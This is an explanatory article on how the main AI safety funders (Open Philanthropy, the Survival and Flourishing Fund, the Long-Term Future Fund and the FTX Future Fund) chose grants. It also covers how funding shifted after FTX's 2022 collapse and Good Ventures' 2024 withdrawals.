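# Open Philanthropy and the other AI safety funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund

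## The four funders and how they divided the field before November 2022

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. For much of its history, the field has depended on private donations, and most of the donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out where a donation does the most good. Four grantmakers stood out in the years before November 2022: Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the FTX Future Fund. They agreed on much of what deserved funding but differed in whose money they gave out and how they chose recipients.

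### Whose money, and who decided

Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator. For most of 2013 only two people put much time into it, but during 2014 GiveWell counted five of its eighteen full-time staff as working mainly on the project. It became a separate organisation in 2017. A staff member, the "grant investigator", handles each grant and, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, approves its public description. Over the years to 2024 the median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and the mean about $1.67 million, so a few very big grants made up most of the money. A staff investigation suits an institute that wants several years of support better than a student who needs $5,000 by June.

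The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Tallinn had been giving to. The SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide what to give. The evaluators are part-timers called Recommenders, who change from round to round. Rounds came about twice a year from 2020 and took months. In the late 2021 round, applications closed on 23 August and grants were due at the end of November. The median AI safety grant was about $100,000.

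The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which pools donations from the public, though it also drew on Open Philanthropy for money and staff. An early call for applications sought individuals and small teams who needed more than $10,000 but less than existing grantmakers were likely to give, which the fund put at roughly $100,000. Anyone could apply, and a handful of part-time managers scored the applications. The chair, Asya Bergal, counted 129 applications for the spring 2021 round, 33 of which the managers had rejected without a full evaluation (abergal, 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*). The fund made 27 grants worth $1.65 million between November 2020 and April 2021. *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) lists them, from $2,491 for writing a paper to $250,000 for a doctorate. The managers did not have to agree on a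 grant. Bergal wrote that strong excitement from one manager weighed heavily, and that many grants had fallen below the bar of one or more of the others.

The Future Fund was the last of the four to start and had the most money to spend quickly. It launched at the end of February 2022 as a programme of the FTX Foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the foundation with some help from three colleagues. In its launch announcement, the fund promised to spend at least $100 million that year and said it might spend as much as $1 billion. A team of four ran it, with no programme officers for particular fields, and treated the year as a test of ways to give away a lot of money with few staff.

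The FTX Future Fund made some of its grants through an open call. More than 1,700 people applied in three weeks, and the fund supported 69 projects, or 4 per cent, for about $26 million. It also used regranting, which meant giving independent people a budget to make grants from. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) gave the reason: "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." More than 100 regrantors received budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff screened each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, based partly on whether it later backed the projects they had seeded.

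By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. More than half of the money, $73 million, went to 25 grants that staff had found themselves. In AI, however, regrantors made 60 of the 76 grants and directed $11 million of the $20 million. The fund judged regranting its most promising method. Most regrants looked like opportunities it would otherwise have missed, and they took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. This was the fund's assessment of its own work after four months, when more than half the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

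Yearly totals are rough because the funders defined the field differently. All spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. In 2019 effective altruists spent about $40 million on it, by an estimate based on Open Philanthropy's grants database. Open Philanthropy's own figure varied from year to year because some grants covered several years, such as the five-year, $11 million grant to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, which include biosecurity and other causes, add up to $2.0 million in 2019, $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 and $18.1 million in 2022. The Future Fund committed as much to AI alone in about four months as the SFF had given to all causes in 2021. The LTFF spent $1.4 million on all its causes in 2020 and expected to manage $3–8 million in 2021.

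### The S-Process

The SFF's method is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it roughly as follows. Each Recommender gives a marginal value function for each application, which shows how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the applicant already has. This value normally falls as funding grows, because the first $50,000 might pay for an essential employee and the fifth $50,000 for a nicer office. An algorithm then cycles through the Recommenders, each time giving a small sum to the applicant that Recommender values most at that point. The Recommenders look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, change their numbers and run the algorithm again. The funders set similar functions for the Recommenders, which determine how much money each one allocates, and can adjust the final amounts.

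In an invented example of the turn-taking, two Recommenders, Mara and Theo, allocate $120,000 in slices of $20,000. The funder trusts them equally, so each gets three turns. The applicants are an established institute, a training course and a new two-person group. The numbers are the value each Recommender sees in each successive slice.

| Recommender and applicant | 1st slice | 2nd slice | 3rd slice | 4th slice |
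|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara: institute | 11 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Mara: course | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Mara: new group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theo: institute | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Theo: course | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Theo: new group | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Mara starts and gives the institute its first slice. Theo gives the new group its first slice (6), which beats a second for the institute (4) or a first for the course (3). Mara gives the institute its second slice (9). Theo gives the new group its second (4), since a slice for the institute or the course would be worth only 3. Mara then gives the course its first slice (7), which beats a third for the institute (6). Theo uses the last turn to give the institute its third slice (3), since a slice for the course or the new group would be worth only 2. The institute ends up with $60,000, the new group with $40,000 and the course with $20,000.

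The new group came second even though Mara thought it worthless. If the two had averaged their scores and funded the six best slices, the institute would have received $80,000, the course $40,000 and the new group nothing. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since Theo could have got the group funded by multiplying its scores by ten. Exaggerating gains much less under turn-taking, because Theo's scores only affect Theo's own turns. The SFF intends the system to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and warns that the grants do not represent the Recommenders' average opinion. A Recommender who thinks a grant is a mistake can argue against it in the meetings and can publicly disown it, which the announcement marks with an asterisk. The funder has more power, and could have left the new group with nothing by giving Mara all six turns.

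One drawback of this method is that when a round has plenty of money, Recommenders still have turns left after fully funding their favourites, so applicants they only mildly approve of can get grants. Another is that it favours large requests. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the most an applicant could use, an applicant who could use $1 million reaches half the starting value after $500,000, while one who could use only $100,000 reaches it after $50,000.

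### The giver's dilemma

Theo gave the institute nothing until the last turn because Mara was already funding it. This does no harm within a round, because the algorithm tracks everyone's contributions. Separate funders have no such algorithm, so they are more tempted to let someone else pay.

GiveWell faced the problem of donor coordination early, when it was advising Good Ventures and thousands of smaller donors on the same charities. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from December 2014, describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob intends to pay, she does best to spend her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait, and the charity may go without money in the meantime. GiveWell's ideal was for the two to be honest and pay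 half each.

Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season rather than waiting until the end of the year to top up each charity to its target. GiveWell rejected waiting because a small donor's gift to one charity would then only have freed Good Ventures' money for another. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and would post a notice only when one was sure to reach its maximum.

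The hardest case involved a donor who had told GiveWell in confidence that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million, while the donor thought it could use $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, the charity would have ended up with $6.3 million and the donor would have had a good reason never to share a plan again. If the donor had kept quiet and given the money at the end, the total would have been $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals.

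Two weeks later, in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*, GiveWell turned this into a policy for money that donors had left to its discretion. Once a charity reached its funding target, GiveWell could stick to the announced allocation and overfund it, or move the money to where the need was greatest, which would cancel out other people's choices. As a compromise, it would move the money but raise a charity's target by half the gift of any donor who wrote in to object.

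By 2015 Open Philanthropy was calling the fixed-share approach "splitting". The large donor covers a set percentage of the gap in a given year, so that a small donor's extra dollar adds a full dollar. The opposite was "funging", where the large donor cuts its own gift in response. The blog post *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out that splitting can still cause some funging, because gaps carry over from year to year. If the large donor pays half of whatever is missing each year, a dollar given today can shrink next year's gap by a dollar and the large donor's next cheque by fifty cents. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that the whole framing treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong, and argued that a fair share has to reflect how much larger Good Ventures is than the rest. His objection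 also applies to AI safety, where one donor was so much larger than the others that an even split would have been hard to call fair.

The AI safety funders mostly decided case by case how to share costs. In 2021 the LTFF gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge and expected that the SFF would want to support it too. It therefore arranged that the first $120,000 of anything the SFF decided to give Krueger would come back to the LTFF. The lab could have its money at once, and the LTFF would not necessarily bear the whole cost. In 2023 the SFF had a simpler arrangement with Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn largely paid for. Lightspeed set its grant amounts first, and the SFF's Recommenders worked from those.

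### Small, new and urgent projects

Staff investigations and twice-yearly rounds work best for organisations with a record and money in reserve. They are less suited to a person who wants to try research for six months, a group that is three weeks old, or someone who must answer a job offer within days. The LTFF was meant to fund individuals and very small projects. For urgent requests, the SFF set up Speculation Grants, in which volunteers with their own budgets can fund an organisation at any time of year without waiting for a committee. The SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* put the combined budget at about $4 million, and a later SFF forum post put it at about $10 million, spread over about 20 people. A grantor's budget grows or shrinks according to how the S-Process later values the grants. A commenter on that post warned that if a disastrous grant can never count for less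 than zero, grantors who want bigger budgets have reason to gamble on projects with a small chance of great success and a real chance of doing harm.

The Future Fund's regrantors funded some of the same kinds of work, with more money and less paperwork. One of them read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student whose offer from a law firm was about to lapse. The regrantor proposed a grant for biosecurity work, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach turned the firm down. A funder on a six-month cycle probably could not have acted in time. The FTX Future Fund had hoped its open call would attract technology founders from outside the field, but it reported that most of the applications it liked came from people already working in its areas or from effective altruists.

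The four funders did not hold four independent opinions. When a reader of the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement asked what it would add to Open Philanthropy, which seemed to have more money than projects, the fund answered that its work was "highly continuous with Open Phil's work" and its worldview very similar. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and also helped design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants. Someone with an odd idea could find a regrantor or a Recommender who liked it, but had to know where to look. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but it had no systematic way to find its grantees further money.

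The small applicants lacked mentors as well as money. A commenter asked Bergal why the LTFF did not help the people it rejected to find better projects, and Bergal replied that this would take mentors, and that the field had none to spare. The fund was also running short of money. Its spring 2021 round was set to use up most of its balance, so it applied to the SFF for $1–1.5 million to cover the gap. Another commenter asked why Open Philanthropy didn't just give it $1 million a year. Bergal said that the fund would probably turn to larger institutional funders if the gap persisted.

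## The Future Fund's collapse and the separation from the Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to 2023

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. FTX, which had defrauded its customers, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's leaders resigned together that week and said it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022), up from about $132 million in June. Grantees had received less than that, because some awards came in instalments. Grantees who had been paid could not be sure of keeping the money, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can sue to recover gifts it made before it failed (a "clawback"). The awards included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors, to make its own grants, so the collapse could also hurt people who had never dealt with the Future Fund.

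### The pause

Within days of FTX's collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a statement saying that none of the money Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX and that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist areas over the coming decades. But it was pausing most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the effective altruism community for about a month while it decided how far to raise its funding bar. Staff could still make urgent grants that looked well above any likely bar, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and give core grantees what they needed to avoid damaging disruption.

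Open Philanthropy did not offer to take over the Future Fund's grants. Karnofsky's reason was that Open Philanthropy now had more projects to choose from and so would have to fund a smaller share of them. Suppose ten projects cost $1 million each, and everyone ranks them in the same order. A funder with $5 million and another with $3 million can together pay for the top eight. If the second funder disappears, the first does the most good by funding the top five, regardless of who funded them before. The three projects that lose funding may include some that the first funder had chosen itself.

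That argument assumes the $5 million was fixed, but Open Philanthropy could have increased its yearly budget by drawing on later years' money. A commenter on Karnofsky's statement urged it to spend much more for the next year or so. Another pointed out that the people and ideas were the same as before but there was less money to fund them, so the next dollar should do an unusual amount of good. They suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, and starting there. Someone who disagreed doubted that many of the projects would ever find a new funder. They argued that funding a weak project for one to three years while it looked for one would waste money, and that a three-month exit grant might be kinder and cheaper. The disagreement was mostly about whether the shortage would pass. If new donors were likely to appear in a few years,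 it made sense to spend heavily until they did.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value over 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* by Alexander Berger, Karnofsky's co-chief executive. Much of the fall came from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024 the assets had regained about half of what they lost, but were still roughly 25 per cent below their value at the end of 2021.

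The loss of future FTX money mattered more to Open Philanthropy's planning than the grants already promised. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) said that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, "very wrongly, in hindsight". Without it, expected philanthropic spending on global catastrophic risks (the name that replaced "longtermist" in 2023) fell by more than half. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done grows with the logarithm of total spending on a field, so halving that spending doubles the value of the next dollar. On that assumption, the collapse was a reason to move money from Open Philanthropy's other causes to catastrophic risks, and also a reason to reject catastrophic-risk grants that would have passed a year earlier.

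### The stranded grantees

Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from people the collapse had hurt, including those who had never received all the money the Future Fund had promised them and those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. It said it did not yet know how it would treat the latter group, or whether the law would let them give the money back. A staff member added that organisations unwilling to pay salaries out of money they might have to return should apply too.

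Open Philanthropy judged applications by the same standard as other longtermist grants, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. One reader asked whether it could promise to cover clawbacks instead, which might cost little and save grantees a lot of worry. Staff said they did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that a creditor who would not bother to sue a penniless student might well sue one backed by a rich foundation.

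Open Philanthropy recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, less than half a per cent of what the Future Fund had awarded. That figure covers only career changes. Open Philanthropy's database lists grants to organisations among the rest of its giving, and there is no published total for all its help to Future Fund grantees.

### A higher bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year, and Karnofsky explained the new bar on 30 January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Each team leader had ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky had merged the lists and added some grants by FTX-linked funders. A grant was supposed to rank above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Sometimes the rankers split a grant, so that its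 first $1 million might rank far above its second.

They then needed to decide how far down the list to go. Karnofsky worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments grew at 5 per cent a year after inflation, spending about 8 per cent of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5 per cent would exhaust it in 50. He assumed that longtermist work would get between 30 and 50 per cent of all Open Philanthropy's money.

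The team divided the ranked list into tiers and agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in the top four. It would fund a tier-five grant if the grant took little time to investigate, with a warning that support might not last. By value, about 40 per cent of its recent longtermist grants would have made the top four tiers, and about 70 per cent the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 per cent would have qualified for funding. Spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace.

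This method starts from a sustainable budget and sets the bar for grants to fit it. It does not show whether a dollar would do more good in 2023 than in 2030, which the people calling for emergency spending wanted to know. Karnofsky agreed that the ideal method would compare each grant with the worst one Open Philanthropy would make in the future, but he had never seen such estimates turn out good enough to trust over informal judgment.

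A higher bar did not have to reduce spending, because the number of good applicants was growing, and Karnofsky expected longtermist giving to stay flat or rise. Berger reported a year later that it had not increased much in 2023, and blamed slow hiring for some of the missed opportunities. Between 2019 and 2022, grants in these areas had grown more than sevenfold while the staff handling them had only doubled. Some projects above the new bar may therefore have gone unfunded because nobody had time to look at them.

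The best-known grant to fall below the funding bar was for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy had received the proposal when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. It later asked the charity that owned the house to sell it. Berger regretted the damage to other people's reputations more than the spending, and argued that funders whose old grants all still look good after their expected funding halves "weren't spending aggressively enough before".

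The bar was hard for anyone outside Open Philanthropy to use, because Karnofsky had defined it by reference to particular grants that staff knew well and did not publish the list. A commenter who worked on starting new charities asked for the list, arguing that founders could then design projects that would pass and other funders could see which gaps to fill. People from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, two grantees, offered to have their own tiers made public. Someone at the Atlas Fellowship made the same offer but withdrew it, thinking readers would mistake a rough judgment of one grant for a verdict on the organisation. That worry was fair, but without the list smaller funders had to guess which projects Open Philanthropy would now refuse.

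### How close the two funders were

Many of the people who lost money or fell below the new bar were natural applicants for the LTFF. The fund had already grown fast, from 211 applications and 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. The average grant was still small, at about $35,000, and the share of applications accepted had risen from 16 to 30 per cent.

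Open Philanthropy funded a good part of this growth. It provided 40 per cent of the LTFF's funding in 2022 according to EA Funds (2023), or about half according to an estimate from public grant databases. Its share was 84 per cent for the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had also been paying all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year across its four funds.

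The staff overlapped as well. Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the Infrastructure Fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. At Open Philanthropy, both reported to Claire Zabel, who ran its grants for building the longtermist community. Zabel also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds and was its only full-time employee.

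Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its grants, and other donors had provided most of the LTFF's money since its founding. But Open Philanthropy still influenced the fund indirectly. Parikh described several conversations with fund managers who, according to EA Funds, wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought they should. A former LTFF manager said that busy part-timers had relied on personal networks, and on Open Philanthropy's opinion when a large or unfamiliar organisation applied.

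Bergal's reflections on leaving the chair describe the practical problems of holding both jobs. The fund had switched from three rounds a year to accepting applications at any time. This brought in grants that other funders would have missed, but it gave the managers, most of whom worked between three and ten hours a week, constant deadlines. FTX's failure brought more applications and made each decision harder, because rejected applicants had fewer other funders to turn to. The median reply took 29 days and the mean 54. Bergal checked most decisions and had become the bottleneck, but could not work more hours, partly because of an agreement with Open Philanthropy about how much time to spend on the LTFF. Bergal also described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine" as discussion among managers dwindled.

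The arrangement also had benefits. Reading the LTFF's applications gave Bergal a sense of what people in the field wanted to do and led Bergal to push Open Philanthropy to move faster and look at some areas sooner.

### The separation

Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff approached Parikh with ideas for separating it from EA Funds, which announced the resulting changes in August. Daniel stepped down as chair of the Infrastructure Fund on 2 August, and Bergal was to step down as chair of the LTFF in October. From then on, EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone who worked at Open Philanthropy chair a fund, although Open Philanthropy employees could still be ordinary fund managers. Parikh would take advice from a different board member.

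Parikh hoped the separation would make small projects less dependent on one funder and people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. After FTX, neither side wanted its reputation to suffer for the other's mistakes. Fundraising was another reason. A long-standing donor wrote in the comments that the two funds had looked like a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and its friends, but later conceded that this might be unfair to the LTFF.

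When asked how the split would bring in different perspectives, Parikh replied that EA Funds would not deliberately depart from Open Philanthropy's views. It would make the grants its own managers thought best, and some of these would differ from Open Philanthropy's choices.

Open Philanthropy replaced fixed grants with a donation match. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 that other people gave, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. With fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could give the LTFF less when others gave more, which is known as funging, whereas the match committed it to giving more.

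Zabel wrote, however, that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants. If a dollar does L units of good at the LTFF and P units in those other grants, the net effect of a $1 gift is L + 2(L − P). For a donor who thinks the two are equally good, the match adds nothing. A donor who thinks the LTFF is half as good should conclude that giving to it does harm on balance, because the gift diverts two dollars from better grants. The match suited people who had looked at the LTFF and preferred it to Open Philanthropy's own choices, and Zabel wanted to empower those people. Zabel therefore warned that the offer "should not necessarily be interpreted as a strong endorsement of the Funds".

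Open Philanthropy would not match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel thought matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. Jaan Tallinn was probably near the $20 million limit, judging by the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. The match also required the funds to keep working broadly as before. They could do something different, but without Open Philanthropy's matching money. This condition was in tension with the hope that the funds would now try things Open Philanthropy disliked.

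### The shortfall

EA Funds thought the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar, a figure Bergal had estimated from the gaps across the field after November 2022. EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month in donations. The match added two dollars for each dollar donated, which would bring the total to $360,000 and leave $640,000 of good projects unfunded. Another $213,000 a month in donations would close the gap.

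That last sum did not account for the cap on Open Philanthropy's contribution. It would have required $4 million from Open Philanthropy over six months, but Open Philanthropy had promised at most $3.5 million.

| LTFF over six months | Donations | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | $0.72m | $1.44m | $2.16m |
| Gap closed, ignoring the cap | $2.00m | $4.00m | $6.00m |
| Gap closed, with the cap | $2.50m | $3.50m | $6.00m |

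EA Funds' later appeal allowed for the cap and added $200,000 for operating costs, which brought the request to about $2.7 million in donations.

An obvious objection to the LTFF's independence is that it came when the fund could least afford it. Its managers thought good projects were at risk. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants the LTFF had ever had the chance to make. Many were for people finishing SERI MATS, a research training programme, who needed money soon to carry on. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. Parikh admitted that the LTFF would turn away projects that other funders would have thought good enough, and that EA Funds would have to spend much more time raising money. One reader suggested offering more applicants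 a third of what they had asked for. Parikh said the fund already adjusted budgets, but worried that applicants would feel unable to refuse a bad deal.

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, no longer considered it very short of money for the six months. It was still $2.7 million below the $6 million target, a shortfall of $450,000 a month. On 21 December, more than a month before the deadline, Zhang announced that donors had used up the whole match, which took $1.75 million in donations.

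The separation did not at first reduce Open Philanthropy's funding for the LTFF. EA Funds paid out about $12 million through the fund in 2022. If Open Philanthropy supplied 40 per cent of that, it was giving about $2.4 million every six months, while the full match was worth $3.5 million. The shortage came more from the fund's greater ambitions and from a fall in other donations after FTX's collapse and a slump in technology shares. But the LTFF's funding became less certain, because in August nobody knew whether the match would be filled, and Open Philanthropy had promised nothing after January.

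The objection has more force for the Infrastructure Fund, which had relied most on Open Philanthropy and had the fewest other donors. Open Philanthropy had provided 84 per cent of its roughly $13 million a year, or about $5.5 million every six months. By late December the fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its match, and Zhang did not expect it to reach the limit.

Open Philanthropy later recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513, to distribute through the two funds and to help pay their operating costs.

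## Good Ventures' withdrawals and the debate over relying on one donor, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It would also take on no new causes for the time being, though it expected its total giving to keep growing. It said that it had expanded faster than its leaders could keep up with, and that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's.

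### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The announcement did not name the sub-causes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander Berger gave one example from AI: research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to take up. A fuller list came in January 2025 from Benjamin Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. Todd had been a Recommender in the SFF's 2024 round and sorted the dropped work into categories of Todd's own:

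- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- "post-alignment" questions, such as digital sentience and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, including the website LessWrong, its operator Lightcone Infrastructure and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- outreach to high-school students

Good Ventures also left areas outside AI, such as the welfare of wild animals and farmed insects.

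People close to the decisions confirmed parts of this list. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, and that almost any "rationality community building" ruled a project out, even as a small part of its work. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy. The team member called the boundaries fuzzy and said the team recommended such groups to other donors.

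A cut that was small for Good Ventures could be large for a grantee. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records that Lightcone was due $2.96 million over two years, or $1.48 million a year, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work outside LessWrong and new projects. Lightcone was by then spending only about $3 million a year, so the money covered about half its costs. Habryka put Good Ventures' giving through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year, so Lightcone received about a quarter of 1 per cent of it. Dropping twenty grantees of this size would have reduced that giving by just under 5 per cent.

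### Moskovitz and his critics

Dustin Moskovitz gave his reasons in a long exchange on the forum. He wrote that every cause took some of his energy, and that he minded this most where he lacked conviction. Insect welfare did not cost much, but he was not persuaded that it was better than helping chickens or pigs, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. He had deferred on such choices "for a really long time, until it became too much".

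Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He thought this too narrow, because he was also short of time and political influence and felt responsible for what his money did. He did not want to find out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He also doubted that giving money to an independent regranter would help. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because he had once funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin. He thought research on digital minds was worth funding but feared it would make people think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. A different donor could fund it with less harm to the rest of the field.

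Habryka thought the "weird" subjects were among the most valuable things Open Philanthropy had supported. They had also attracted other donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, so abandoning them could leave the field with fewer funders. Moskovitz, however, believed the movement had been losing its appeal to other funders as it expanded into these areas. His claim is harder to check than Habryka's, because it is difficult to know who stayed away or what put them off.

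Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged Lightcone from working on the SFF and Lightspeed Grants, both of which might have brought in new donors. One reader thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for these, since he was their main donor. Habryka replied that Lightcone had wanted money to build and run a system that other donors could use, not money to give away. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. He wrote that when FTX came along, it had felt as though the field was getting multiple funders.

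Because Good Ventures gave little detail, small donors asked for a list of the abandoned areas so that they could help fill the gaps. Moskovitz did not want to explain particular decisions, because each explanation gave people something new to attack. Another commenter compared the withdrawals to a mass layoff and thought a funder leaving a whole area owed its grantees more notice, as employers do when they lay off hundreds of people in the same trade, who then have a harder time finding new jobs.

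Moskovitz answered the charge that he had too much control by saying that his "apparent power" came from the lack of other donors. He said he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board, or enlarge it to dilute his vote. He was largely right about grantees, since a different board could not have helped Lightcone unless somebody else paid. But Open Philanthropy itself said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, its chair, accounted for most of its grantmaking and also covered its operating costs. Good Ventures would therefore still be funding the salaries of staff who advised another donor. For this reason, Habryka thought that a new donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of those staff away and set up a separate organisation.

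### Who filled the gaps

The largest response came from Tallinn, through the SFF. The fund had expected its 2024 round to give out between $5 million and $15 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the total reached $19.86 million, of which Recommenders had endorsed $19.01 million. The rest came from Speculation Grants that were larger than the Recommenders thought the recipients should get. Twelve Recommenders worked in a main track and two smaller ones for "fairness" and "freedom".

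The best-known groups affected by the withdrawals got only about 6 per cent of the money the Recommenders endorsed. The Foundation for American Innovation got $518,000, Lightcone $513,500 and MIRI $54,000. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm got $2.8 million, and Todd noted that they were not receiving Open Philanthropy money either.

Lightcone could not rely on the SFF to replace the funding it had lost. Historically, about half the SFF's Recommenders had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends of its staff. Tallinn had also helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, and planned to hold back half of any future grants until he had withheld $1.29 million. Buterin and McCaleb had each given Lightcone $1 million in 2023, but its spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million.

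### Could other donors do better than Good Ventures?

Todd argued that other donors could do more good per dollar by funding the groups that Good Ventures would not. Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so these groups had access to only about a quarter of the total, he guessed. He estimated that the funding bar they faced in the SFF round was 1.5 to 3 times as high as Good Ventures' bar. If so, their best unfunded projects would do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as a project Good Ventures would only just fund.

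The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulated what the Recommenders would have done with more money. If the best opportunities were in the abandoned areas, the next $5 million should have gone there. The Foundation for American Innovation would have received none of that $5 million and only $180,000 of the next $10 million. Lightcone and MIRI are not on the list. MATS, which Open Philanthropy already supported, would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million. The simulation is weak evidence, since it left out small sums and could not correct for the absence of Lightcone's friends, and Todd warned that Recommenders had put less thought into how to allocate the extra money. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the abandoned areas had the largest gaps left after Tallinn's grants.

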